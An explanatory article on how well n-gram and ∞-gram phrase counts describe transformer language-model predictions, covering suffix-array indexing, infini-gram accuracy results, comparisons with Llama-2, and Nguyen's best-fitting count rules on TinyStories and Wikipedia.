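# How much of language model prediction n-gram statistics explain

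## N-gram models and how agreement with them is measured

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The large language models behind current chatbots are transformers, a type of neural network, and most of their training consists of predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of existing writing. An n-gram model is an older and far simpler language model that works by counting. It takes the last few words of the text so far, finds every place where the same words occur in a body of text (a corpus), and turns the counts of what came next into probabilities.

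N-gram models and transformers produce the same sort of output, so their predictions can be compared one by one. The comparison shows how much of a transformer's next-word prediction could be read off a table of phrase counts from its training data. This bears on a long-running dispute over whether transformers only match patterns in their training text. If phrase counts reproduced nearly every prediction, that claim would have a precise and fairly deflating meaning. A poor match would not refute the claim, because a model could still be matching patterns more complex than phrases.

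### Counting phrases

Language models split text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The context is everything before the token to be predicted, and the next-token distribution is the full list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, adding up to 1. A bigram is a run of two tokens, a trigram a run of three, and an n-gram a run of n. An n-gram model looks at the last n−1 tokens of the context and ignores the rest, a simplification that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, call the Markov assumption. Its probabilities are ratios of counts:

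P(w | last n−1 tokens) = count(last n−1 tokens, then w) ÷ count(last n−1 tokens)

Take a corpus of four sentences:

- the cat sat on the mat
- the dog sat on the rug
- the dog chased the cat
- the cat slept on the rug

The word "the" occurs eight times. "Cat" follows it three times, "dog" and "rug" twice each, and "mat" once. To predict the word after "on the", a bigram model uses only "the", so its top prediction is "cat", with probability 3/8. A trigram model uses "on the", which occurs three times, and gives "rug" probability 2/3 and "mat" 1/3. The extra word of context changes the top prediction and reduces the probability of "cat" to zero. The longer phrase "sat on the" occurs only twice, followed once by "mat" and once by "rug". Longer phrases are more specific, but the number of examples of each falls quickly.

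Now suppose the text runs "behind the". That phrase never occurs in the corpus, so the trigram ratio is zero divided by zero. Backoff is the usual remedy: drop the oldest token of the context, and keep dropping, until the corpus contains what remains. Here that leaves "the", and the prediction is "cat" at 3/8 again. (A model that starts from the entire context and backs off in this way needs no fixed n at all, which is the idea of the ∞-gram model.)

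Many older systems back off separately for each candidate word. "On the" is in the corpus but "on the cat" is not, so such a system scores "cat" from its bigram count and "rug" from its trigram count. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infini-gram* that the results no longer form a valid distribution. The probabilities of "rug" and "mat" already sum to 1, so adding "cat" brings the total above 1. The proper fix is to discount the longer counts, which leaves some probability for the shorter ones.

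Brants, Xu and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, used backoff without normalizing the scores. Their method, stupid backoff, multiplies the score by a fixed factor each time it drops to a shorter context, and they found that 0.4 worked well. In the toy corpus, after "on the", "rug" scores 2/3 and "mat" 1/3. "Cat" and "dog" never follow "on the", so they drop one step, to their frequencies after "the", and score 0.4 × 3/8 = 0.15 and 0.4 × 2/8 = 0.10. "Sat" never follows "the" either, so it drops two steps, to its overall frequency of 2 in 23 words, and scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 2/23, or about 0.014. The scores add up to more than 1, so they are not probabilities, but they still rank the candidates.

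Smoothing moves some probability from sequences in the corpus to sequences that the corpus lacks. A corpus may contain "ruby" and "slippers" without containing "ruby slippers", and a model that gives the pair zero probability also gives zero to any text that includes it. The simplest method is to add one to every count, but this is crude. In a small corpus of restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, it cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, because so much probability goes to pairs that never occur. Interpolation does better by taking a weighted average of the unigram (single-word), bigram and trigram estimates, with weights fitted on separate text. Raw, backed-off and smoothed counts can give quite different distributions for the same context, so a transformer may be close to one n-gram prediction and far from another.

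### From Shannon to web-scale tables

The mathematics goes back to Andrey Markov, who in 1913 used 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* to calculate how likely a vowel was, given the previous one or two letters. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used the same idea to generate imitation English. Sampling letters at random produced gibberish, while sampling each letter based on the previous two produced pronounceable nonsense. Sampling each word based on the previous one produced a passage that begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Shannon observed that the samples held together over about twice the range covered by the statistics used to make them.

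Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon tried to measure how much such statistics leave out. He used entropy, the average uncertainty about the next letter, in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). For a 27-symbol alphabet of letters and the space, he put the entropy at 4.76 bits if all symbols are equally likely, 4.03 given letter frequencies, 3.32 given pairs and about 3.1 given triples. Tables for longer sequences did not exist, so Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the right answer after each guess. The person got 89 of 129 right. In a larger test with 100 preceding letters in view, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, from which Shannon calculated that between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty remained. The longer context therefore removes more than half of the uncertainty that three-letter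 statistics leave. Three letters is less than a typical word, so the comparison does not show how well a large table of word sequences would have done.

Linguists then largely lost interest for some decades. Noam Chomsky had argued from 1956 on that such processes could not completely model a speaker's grammatical knowledge, and many linguists took this as a reason to avoid statistics. Engineers revived n-grams in the 1970s, when groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon independently used them to build speech recognisers.

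The tables then grew as more text became available. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, announced that Google would publish counts from just over a trillion words of public web pages. The longest entries were the 1.18 billion five-word sequences that occurred at least 40 times. In the four-word list, "serve as the initial" has a count of 5,331 and "serve as the indispensable" has a count of 111. Sequences rarer than the cut-off were left out. The "large language models" in the title of the 2007 translation paper by Brants and colleagues are also n-gram models. Such tables could not go much beyond five words. Liu and colleagues estimate that a full 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes.

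### Transformers, loss and perplexity

A transformer makes predictions using weights rather than stored counts. The weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts in small steps to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Every context passes through the same weights, so what the network learns from one phrase can change its predictions for another. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and tokens that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. Nothing in the toy corpus connects "behind" with "on", but a network trained on enough text containing both could favour "rug" after "behind the" without a single example of the phrase, whereas an n-gram model needs the identical words. The other difference is attention, an operation that gives each earlier token a weight and mixes in information from the tokens accordingly, so a name from a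 thousand tokens back can affect the next word. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) describes attention as a soft way of selecting context. An n-gram model always uses only the last n−1 tokens.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over all tokens in the text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token:

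loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | tokens before it)

A token that got probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One that got 0.5 adds 0.69, and one that got 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss rises sharply when a model gives very low probability to the token that actually occurs. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. One can think of it as the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over three colours has a perplexity of 3. Jurafsky and Martin built n-gram models from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for single-word frequencies, 170 for bigrams and 109 for trigrams, so most of the improvement came from adding one word of context.

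The loss also gives a reason to expect some agreement between transformers and counts, because it is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the real frequencies of the continuations. Riis (2026) states this as a theorem in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*: minimising expected cross-entropy recovers the true next-token distribution of the text if the type of model can represent it, and otherwise the closest one it can represent. When a context appears thousands of times in the training data, the counts are a good estimate of that distribution, so training pushes the transformer towards them. The count is a poor estimate for a context that appears only once, and a new context has no count. The theorem does not determine what a transformer will do in these cases. Riis uses n-gram models as an exactly solvable case and explicitly does not claim that transformers behave like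 them.

### Measures of agreement

Accuracy is the share of tokens where a model's top prediction matches the actual text. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where two models put the same token first, whether or not that token is the one in the text. Published work uses these terms inconsistently. Nguyen uses "top1-accuracy" for the match between a transformer and a count-based rule, which is top-1 agreement as defined here. Liu and colleagues use "agreement" for the match between a count-based model and human-written text, which is accuracy. These percentages therefore measure different quantities and should not be compared directly.

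Small counts often produce ties for the most likely next token. To handle them, Nguyen divides the number of top tokens that the two predictions share by the number that are top in either. In the toy corpus, "mat" and "rug" tie after "sat on the". If a transformer ranks only "rug" first, the position scores one half.

Total variation distance compares whole distributions. Take the difference between the two probabilities for each token, ignore the signs, add up and halve. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. It need not move with top-1 agreement, as two pairs of distributions over three tokens show:

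| One model | Other model | Total variation distance | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.3 | no |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | yes |

The closer pair disagrees on the top prediction, while the more distant pair agrees. If one model's top prediction leads its runner-up by more than twice the distance between the distributions, the other model must have the same top prediction. Conflicts like the one in the top row therefore arise when the lead is small relative to the distance. This will happen a lot in ordinary text, where several continuations are often reasonable.

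Correlation compares two models across many positions. A researcher records one number per position for each model, typically the probability (or its logarithm) that the model gave to the actual token, and measures how closely the two series rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that one series is an exact straight-line function of the other, with a positive slope, but the numbers themselves can still differ. If a transformer gives three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 and an n-gram model gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the correlation is 1 even though the transformer's probabilities are twice as large.

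For a straight-line fit with one predictor, the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 49%. Both figures also reflect that some tokens are easier than others for any model to predict. Almost any model gives a high probability to the second half of a common word and a low one to the first word of a new paragraph, so the predictions of two models with little else in common would still correlate.

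### Three separate questions

Discussions of n-grams and transformers tend to conflate whether the n-gram model predicts the text, whether it predicts what the transformer predicts, and whether the transformer computes the n-gram model.

An n-gram model's accuracy or perplexity on text outside the corpus measures how well it predicts text. This can be computed without a transformer, but it is a poor guide to how closely the two models match. Suppose an n-gram model is right on 50% of tokens and a transformer on 60%. Their top-1 agreement could be as low as 10%, if their correct predictions overlap as little as possible, or as high as 90%, if the transformer is right wherever the n-gram model is and they make the same mistakes wherever both are wrong.

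An experiment with artificial languages shows the gap from the other side. In *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), transformers had to continue strings from a language whose true next-token probabilities the experimenters knew, and with enough training they predicted those probabilities better than n-gram models did. Yet the large transformer's predictions lay at an average total variation distance of 0.21 from a 3-gram model and 0.36 from the true probabilities. The n-gram model was the worse guide to the language and still a better guide to the transformer than the language itself was. (Its counts came from the prompt, the text in front of the model, and not from the training data. Prompt n-grams and corpus n-grams are different things, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other.)

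A match between outputs cannot show whether a transformer computes n-gram statistics internally. In Shannon's 1951 guessing game, a person who relies on only the last N letters could in principle write down a guess for every possible sequence of N letters, and Shannon noted that this list could then replace the person. Any predictor with a limited context is equivalent to a lookup table in this sense, but the equivalence does not show that the predictor uses one. A transformer with a maximum context length is trivially equivalent to an astronomically large table of its own predictions, so the substantive claim is that the table's entries agree with counts from the corpus.

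Nguyen distinguishes describing a prediction from explaining it. Choosing the best-fitting count-based rule after seeing the transformer's prediction gives a description. An explanation would have to give reasons for the fit, so that one could tell in advance which rule will fit and when. Even if that were possible, the network might compute its predictions by some method other than counting, and only experiments on its internal parts could rule this out.

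## Matching the longest phrase found in the corpus

Google's tables stopped at five-word phrases because each extra word adds an enormous number of distinct phrases to store. A suffix array avoids this problem by storing a sorted list of positions in the corpus instead of the phrases themselves. With the list and the corpus, a program can count a phrase of any length on demand. Liu and colleagues used suffix arrays to build an n-gram model with no upper limit on n, then tested its predictions on human writing and transformer output.

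### Counting with a suffix array

A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. Take the first two sentences of the toy corpus, run them together and number the words: the (1) cat (2) sat (3) on (4) the (5) mat (6) the (7) dog (8) sat (9) on (10) the (11) rug (12). One suffix starts at each word, and sorting the twelve suffixes alphabetically gives this list:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
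|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | cat sat on the mat … |
| 2 | 8 | dog sat on the rug |
| 3 | 6 | mat the dog sat … |
| 4 | 4 | on the mat the dog … |
| 5 | 10 | on the rug |
| 6 | 12 | rug |
| 7 | 3 | sat on the mat … |
| 8 | 9 | sat on the rug |
| 9 | 1 | the cat sat on … |
| 10 | 7 | the dog sat on … |
| 11 | 5 | the mat the dog … |
| 12 | 11 | the rug |

The suffix array is only the middle column. The program can look up the words at any position in the corpus itself.

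Suppose the query is "sat on the". In an alphabetical list, all the suffixes that begin with this phrase are next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and the last of them. It starts in the middle, at row 6, "rug". "Sat" comes later in the alphabet, so rows 1 to 6 drop out. The middle of the remainder is row 9, "the cat sat on", which comes after "sat", so rows 9 to 12 drop out too. Rows 7 and 8 remain, both begin with the query, and the count is therefore 2. A search of the same block for "sat on the mat" leaves only row 7, a count of 1, so the probability of "mat" after "sat on the" is 1/2. (A real index puts a marker between documents, so that no phrase can run from one into the next, as "mat the" does here.)

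Each comparison halves the list, so a corpus twice as large needs only one more step. For 1.4 trillion tokens, about 40 halvings find each end of the block. On a corpus of that size, Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, counts a two-token phrase in 20 milliseconds on average and a thousand-token phrase in 19. Phrase length makes almost no difference because most of the time goes to fetching data from the disk, and comparing more tokens adds little.

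The index needs 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the sorted list. The index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens that imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model, therefore takes about 10 terabytes. A table of 5-grams alone would take 28 terabytes. One machine with 128 processors built the index in about two days. The group indexed four corpora with a combined 5 trillion tokens. An ordinary table with the same information would need at least 2 quadrillion entries.

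Stehouwer and van Zaanen (2010) had tried this on a much smaller scale in *Enhanced Suffix Arrays as Language Models*, using a suffix array to choose between candidate corrections, such as two easily confused words. Their program looks up phrases of the same length for every candidate and shortens them all together until at least one occurs in the corpus. This can rank a handful of candidates, but it does not produce a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Their index of 27 million tokens used roughly 500 megabytes of memory, or about 18 bytes per token, and checking 10,000 ten-word sequences took about ten minutes.

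Memory was the main obstacle. In *Compact, Efficient and Unlimited Capacity*, Shareghi, Petri and colleagues (2015) reduced memory use with a compressed suffix tree, which is closely related to the suffix array and takes about as much space as the text. This let them index the whole English Wikipedia, character by character, in 22 gigabytes of memory. But queries ran ten to a hundred times slower than in a leading n-gram toolkit, and long contexts seemed to help little. On proceedings of the European Parliament, perplexity fell steeply from 2-grams to 5-grams and only modestly after that for most languages. They suspected that their smoothing formula discounted long matches too heavily. The corpora may also have been too small, since 8 to 50 million tokens cannot contain many long matches with new text.

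A year later, *Fast, Small and Exact* (Shareghi, Petri and colleagues, 2016) solved much of the speed problem by making queries up to 2,500 times faster. The index still had to fit in memory. Infini-gram keeps its index on disk and reads only the entries a query needs, which allowed a corpus about 500 times larger than any of these earlier models had used.

### The ∞-gram model

The ∞-gram model backs off from the whole context to the longest ending that occurs in the corpus, and predicts from whatever followed it:

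P∞(w | context) = count(longest ending found, then w) ÷ count(longest ending found)

Suppose the context is "a bird sat on the" and the corpus is the twelve-word one above. "Bird" does not occur in the corpus, so the longest ending that does is "sat on the", and "mat" and "rug" each get probability 1/2. The effective n is the length of the matched ending plus one. Here it is 4, because a 4-gram model would make the same prediction. For "my cat sat on the", the match is one word longer, "cat sat on the". The effective n is 5, and "mat" gets probability 1 because it is the only word that follows that phrase in the corpus. Liu and colleagues call an estimate sparse when a single token gets all the probability. One of their examples is the start of a textbook title, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern", which occurs 42 times in a trillion-token corpus and is always followed by "Approach".

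The ∞-gram model uses the same context length for every candidate next token, whereas older systems back off separately for each word. It stops shortening the context once the remaining ending occurs in the corpus, even if a given candidate never follows that ending. Each occurrence of the ending has exactly one next token, so the counts of all the continuations add up to the count of the ending. The probabilities therefore add up to 1 without discounting.

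The program can find the longest match by binary search on the length, as it does in the sorted list, instead of trying every length. This works because if a long ending occurs in the corpus, all the shorter ones do too. Infini-gram computes a full next-token distribution in under 200 milliseconds.

This simple method gives many tokens probability zero, because it does so for any token that never followed the matched phrase in the corpus. One such token in a test document makes the perplexity infinite, so Liu and colleagues report perplexity only for mixtures of the ∞-gram model with neural models, which have lower perplexity than the neural models alone. The ∞-gram model also uses the longest match however rare it is, so a single occurrence of a ten-word phrase overrides ten thousand occurrences of its last nine words.

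### Accuracy on human-written text

For the main test, the group used the Pile, an open corpus of 22 sources, including web pages, academic papers, computer code, patents and emails. They built the index from its training portion, which had about 360 billion tokens after they removed documents that overlapped with the test text. From the validation portion, they took 50 documents per source and cut each to 1,024 tokens, which gave about 50,000 tokens per source and roughly a million in all. Every source has the same weight, so chat logs from a Linux help channel affect the average as much as web pages do.

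A prediction counted as correct if the actual next token got a probability above 0.5. This rule is slightly strict, since a token with probability 0.4 can still be the top prediction. But checking one token is faster than computing the whole distribution, and the group reports that the difference is small.

| Model | Tokens included | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | all | 29% |
| ∞-gram | all | 47% |
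| ∞-gram | effective n of 16 or more | above 75% |
| ∞-gram | sparse estimates | 75% |
| ∞-gram | sparse estimates, effective n of 14 or more | above 80% |

The median effective n was 7 and the mean 9.1, so a typical prediction was based on a match of six tokens. More than 90% of tokens had an effective n of at least 5, so the 5-gram model almost always had a matching phrase. Its low score comes from using too little context rather than from gaps in the corpus.

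Sparse estimates account for most of the correct predictions. They cover more than half of all tokens and are 75% accurate, so they contribute at least 37 of the 47 percentage points of overall accuracy. On the remaining tokens, the ∞-gram model can be right at most about one time in five by the same strict rule. Zero probabilities are also most harmful in the sparse estimates. In a quarter of these cases, the text continued with a token that had never followed the phrase in 360 billion tokens, so the model gave probability zero to more than one in eight of all tokens in the text.

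The number of times the matched phrase occurred in the corpus made little difference to accuracy. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because a handful of examples is usually thought too few to support a prediction from a long n-gram. A long match apparently compensates for the lack of examples. This is probably due in part to the kind of text in which long matches occur, such as licence notices, legal formulas and quotations, which repeat word for word. More context might therefore help less in a passage that nobody has written before.

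The ∞-gram model is good at finishing words that span several tokens, such as "hippopotamus", and set phrases such as "born in". It also completes names once they have begun. In "educated at Trinity College", for example, the first token of "Trinity" makes the rest easy to predict. The model is poor at facts, especially the first token of a name, which Liu and colleagues attribute to too little context. If a passage names a bridge and two sentences later continues "was designed by", the longest match may be little more than those three words. The counts then cover the designers of everything in the corpus, and the bridge's name has no effect on the prediction.

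All these figures depend on how thoroughly the group removed test text from the corpus. If the corpus contained a copy of a test document, the ∞-gram model could reproduce it token by token. The group's filter deleted a training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams also occurred in the test data, which removed 0.6% of the Pile's documents overall and 5.3% of those from the code-hosting site GitHub. Because the threshold is a share of the training document's 13-grams, a long web page that quotes a whole test passage among other material would stay in. The group acknowledges that no rule is obviously right, since an identical sentence may be contamination or one of the many quotations found in real text. A stricter filter would presumably lower the 47% and a looser one would raise it, but the group reports the figure for only one filter.

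The overlap seems to matter. With the same simple method of mixing, the ∞-gram model improved a Llama-2 model's predictions much less on Wikipedia articles written after the corpus was collected than on the Pile's own test documents, though the new articles also differ from the Pile in subject and style. Large amounts of test material also appear on the web. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched 83 terabytes of web pages, using an index compressed to 44% of the size of the text, and found contamination in up to 74.2% of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems.

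### Comparison with Llama-2

The ∞-gram model's accuracy on human text does not show whether a transformer makes the same predictions. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this using Llama-2, a family of transformers that Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They grouped the test tokens by the probability Llama-2 gave each one, then measured the ∞-gram model's accuracy within each group.

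The two models tended to do well on the same tokens, but the relationship was loose. Even where Llama-2 gave the actual token almost no probability, the ∞-gram model was right more than 20% of the time, and about half the time when its estimate was sparse.

When a sparse estimate is correct, the ∞-gram model gives the actual token probability 1. If Llama-2 gives that token a probability near zero, the total variation distance between the two distributions is close to 1, so a table of phrases from the Pile would describe Llama-2 very badly at such positions.

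It is less clear that Llama-2 departed from its own training data, because Meta has not disclosed what that data was. A phrase in the Pile may have been rare or absent in Llama-2's corpus, in which case the disagreement would reflect a difference between the two corpora. Llama-2 may instead have trained on the phrase and still predicted something else. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

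### Text written by language models

The group then applied the ∞-gram model to text that transformers had written. They gave each transformer the first 50 tokens of a Pile document and let it continue to the document's original length. A transformer outputs probabilities for the next token, and a decoding method uses them to pick one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Temperature sampling makes the distribution sharper or flatter, then draws from it at random. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold.

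When the largest Llama-2 model generated text, more random decoding led to shorter matches with the corpus and lower accuracy for the ∞-gram model. Nucleus sampling produced the distribution of effective n closest to that of human writing. Greedy decoding produced longer matches than human writing did, which Liu and colleagues take as a hint that this method relies too heavily on memorised training text.

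Every token in greedily decoded text is the transformer's top prediction. If the ∞-gram model gives that token a probability above 0.5, it is the top prediction of both models. The ∞-gram model's accuracy on greedy text is therefore a lower bound on its top-1 agreement with the transformer. The group found that accuracy on machine-written text was broadly similar to accuracy on human text, which suggests that the two models share a top prediction in about half of cases. The contexts are unusual, however, because the transformer generated nearly all of them and greedy text tends to be repetitive.

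Larger models produced slightly longer matches and higher accuracy under greedy decoding. The group reads this as more memorisation and more verbatim copying. It could also mean that larger models are better at producing common phrasing, and match lengths alone cannot decide between the two. (The novelty of generated text has a literature of its own.)

The same test included GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo, which are older open models. Their text agreed with the ∞-gram model more than Llama-2's did, even though they are mostly smaller. This is probably because they were trained on the Pile, the corpus that supplied the counts. If so, comparisons that use a corpus other than the model's training data will understate how well counts describe a transformer. The comparison with Llama-2 is not exact, because GPT-J and GPT-Neo split text into tokens differently and so needed a separate index.

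In text generated with nucleus or temperature sampling, accuracy rose almost steadily with effective n, as it does in human text. In text generated with greedy decoding, accuracy fluctuated as effective n increased, more rapidly for the smaller models. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the pattern was periodic, with sharp drops at an effective n of 20, 24, 28 and 32. These fluctuations have no accepted explanation. Liu and colleagues suspected that the cause was the positional embeddings, the part of a transformer that encodes where each token stands in the text, and invited others to investigate. Jiacheng Liu's doctoral dissertation repeats this discussion almost unchanged (Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*).

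The suspicion is hard to assess. Effective n measures the length of a match with the corpus, and a match can begin anywhere in the text, so it is unclear why an effect of position would appear at fixed match lengths. The statistical evidence for the periodic drops may also be weaker than the reported p-value of below 10⁻⁹⁹ suggests, because the test treats every token as an independent observation. Tokens in the same document are not independent, and greedy decoding is prone to loops, so a few documents that repeat the same phrase could supply many nearly identical data points. A count by document, with the loops removed, would show whether the pattern remains.

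### Towards counts from a model's own training data

Most of infini-gram's published figures, including the 47%, compare the ∞-gram model's predictions with a text. The Llama-2 comparison uses only the probability that each model assigns to the actual next token. Measuring how well n-gram counts describe a transformer would require comparing the two models' full distributions in the same contexts, with counts from the transformer's training data.

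*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compares the two models with each other using distributional memorization, which is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the ∞-gram model and the transformer give to the tokens of an answer. This correlation can be high even when the probabilities themselves are far apart. Sparse estimates are also a problem, because they are all exactly 0 or 1 and so produce many tied ranks.

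The right training data is also easier to get than it was in 2024. Infini-gram's documentation page *API Endpoint* lists a public index for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model developed by the Allen Institute for AI, which has released all of the model's training data. The index covers about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Anyone can now look up how often a phrase occurred in the training data of a fairly large transformer and what followed it. The institute uses an index of this data for OLMoTrace, a tool that finds verbatim matches between the model's answers and its training text.

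*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) speeds up exact search by keeping a small summary of the sorted list in memory, so that a search needs one disk access instead of the dozens infini-gram needs. Searches run about 33 times faster, but the index for 1.4 trillion tokens takes 21.6 terabytes, roughly twice as much as infini-gram's. The system can also find phrases similar to the query. It represents words as lists of numbers, scores "bronze medals" as a fairly close match for "gold medal", and tolerates an extra or a missing word. Yoneda and colleagues use it for search and for finding contaminated test questions, not to predict the next token. The ∞-gram model needs an exact match, so it ignores an unfamiliar word in the context and everything before it.

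## Fitting a statistical rule to each prediction

Nguyen trained small transformers from scratch on two corpora, one of children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles, so their predictions could be compared with counts from the exact training text. The study went beyond matching the longest phrase by searching several hundred count-based rules for the one closest to the transformer's output on each prediction. This best-fitting rule had the same top prediction as the transformer 79% of the time on the stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. The search used the transformer's own output to pick each rule, so both figures should be interpreted with caution.

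### Keep, drop or wildcard

The rules use at most the last seven tokens of the context. A rule can keep each of these tokens, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. Nguyen based these options loosely on attention. Keeping a token is like attending to it, and dropping it is like ignoring it. The wildcard helps when the exact word hardly matters. For example, the likely next words after "the tired dog" are much the same as after "the brown dog" or "the furry dog", so a rule can replace the adjective with a wildcard and pool the counts.

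Each pattern of kept tokens and wildcards gives a ratio of counts over the training data:

P(w | pattern) = count(pattern, then w) ÷ count(pattern, then any token)

Take the toy corpus of four sentences again (the cat sat on the mat, the dog sat on the rug, the dog chased the cat, the cat slept on the rug) and the context "cat sat on the". Suppose that a transformer gives "rug" a probability of 0.6, "mat" 0.3 and "cat" 0.1. Five of the possible rules are:

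| Treatment of "cat sat on the" | Phrase to look up | Prediction | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep everything | cat sat on the | mat 1 | 0.7 |
| drop "cat" | sat on the | mat 1/2, rug 1/2 | 0.2 |
| wildcard for "sat" | cat _ on the | mat 1/2, rug 1/2 | 0.2 |
| drop "cat" and "sat" | on the | rug 2/3, mat 1/3 | 0.1 |
| drop all but the last word | the | cat 3/8, dog 2/8, rug 2/8, mat 1/8 | 0.525 |

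The wildcard rule matches "cat sat on the" in the first sentence and "cat slept on the" in the fourth, so it counts one "mat" and one "rug". The best-fitting rule is the one with the smallest total variation distance, here "on the". If a different transformer gave "mat" 0.9 and "rug" 0.1, the best-fitting rule for the same context would be the one that keeps all four words.

Dropping a token removes its position from the context, while replacing it with a wildcard keeps the position. A rule that keeps "on" and drops "the" uses the tokens that come directly after "on", which in this corpus are always "the". A rule that keeps "on" and replaces "the" with a wildcard uses the tokens that come two places after "on", which are "rug" twice and "mat" once.

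Nguyen compared three sets of rules, each containing the one before. The smallest set contains the ordinary n-gram rules, which use only the last few tokens. With seven tokens of context, there are eight of these rules, including one that uses no context and predicts from overall token frequencies. Rules in the second set can drop any of the seven tokens, which gives 128 rules. The full set also allows wildcards. Each token can then be kept, dropped or replaced by a wildcard, which gives 2,187 combinations, but many are equivalent, leaving several hundred distinct rules.

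For comparison, Nguyen included backoff, a fixed rule that uses the longest ending found in the training data, up to seven tokens. This is the ∞-gram model with a cap on its length. Backoff always selects one of the eight endings, but it does so without using the transformer's output.

### How often the rules agree with the transformer

The main experiments used TinyStories, a corpus of 480 million tokens of simple stories that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from templates. Very small models can learn to write such text well. Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on four passes through the stories, then compared it with the rules on 100 held-out stories, about 22,000 tokens. For Wikipedia, Nguyen trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on one pass through 4.4 billion tokens, then compared it with the rules on ten held-out passages of 2,048 tokens each, a small sample for an encyclopedia.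 The table gives top-1 agreement and average distance for rules of up to seven tokens.

| Rules | TinyStories agreement | TinyStories distance | Wikipedia agreement | Wikipedia distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff (one fixed rule) | 56.7% | 0.466 | 43.9% | 0.600 |
| Best of the endings | 65.6% | 0.381 | 52.8% | 0.483 |
| Best of the subsets | 71.1% | 0.335 | 58.3% | 0.440 |
| Best of all patterns | 78.0% | 0.274 | 65.0% | 0.388 |

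The published 79% on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia (78.9% and 67.7% before rounding) come from a second way of choosing the rule, based on the largest difference in probability for any single token. This measure favours agreement on the top token, where the largest difference often lies, but it measures overall fit poorly. Nguyen points out that two distributions that spread their probability thinly over different tokens count as close, because no single difference is large. This may be why the best rules look closer to the transformer on Wikipedia (0.150) than on TinyStories (0.170) by this measure, while total variation distance gives the opposite order.

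The first row of the table gives the most direct answer so far to how well ordinary phrase counts predict a transformer's top choice. They match it a little over half the time on very simple stories and well under half the time on Wikipedia. Backoff and the endings draw on the same eight rules, so the difference between them, about nine percentage points on both corpora, comes entirely from choosing the rule after seeing the answer. Dropping tokens from the middle and allowing wildcards add another twelve points, but these steps bring in both new information and many more rules to choose from, and the table cannot separate the two effects.

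Nguyen calls the 78% agreement perhaps remarkably high, given that the transformer's accuracy was only 69.6% on the stories and 54.9% on Wikipedia. The comparison shows that the rules reproduce some of the transformer's mistakes. If the two agree on 78% of story tokens and the transformer is right on about 70%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 8% or so. In one story, which contained the phrase "Roxy loved to climb", both the transformer and its best-fitting rule had "play" as the top prediction after "loved to". But accuracy is a low standard for agreement, because nobody can guess every next word of a story, while another model could in principle match the transformer's top prediction every time. A better standard would be how often two copies of the transformer, trained on the same stories in a different order, agree with each other.

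The remaining distances are large. A distance of 0.274 means that, on average, 27% of the probability would have to move to other tokens to turn the rule's prediction into the transformer's. On Wikipedia, the figure is 39%. Even the best-fitting rule, which usually matches the top of the transformer's ranking, misses much of how the transformer distributes the remaining probability.

### Why a fixed rule stops improving

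On Wikipedia, longer contexts soon stopped helping the backoff rule, while the best-fitting rule continued to improve:

| Maximum tokens of context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff | 24.3% | 36.8% | 42.9% | 43.9% | 43.7% | 43.8% | 43.9% |
| Best of all patterns | 24.3% | 39.2% | 48.8% | 54.4% | 58.5% | 61.9% | 65.0% |

Backoff has two problems with long contexts. Most five-, six- or seven-token phrases in a new article never occur in the training articles, so raising the limit often changes nothing. When a long phrase does occur, backoff has to use it, however few examples there are, which can move its prediction closer to the transformer's or further away. Backoff's distance from the transformer, measured by the largest single difference in probability, grew from 0.359 at three tokens to 0.405 at seven.

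The search over all patterns avoids both problems. It can go back to a shorter phrase whenever a longer one fits badly. It can also use a distant token without matching every token in between, and a pattern that keeps three of the last seven tokens usually has far more matches than the full seven-token phrase. The endings, which cannot do this, improved only from 50.3% to 52.8% as the limit rose from four to seven tokens. But a longer limit also multiplies the number of patterns, so some of the steady rise must come from having more candidates.

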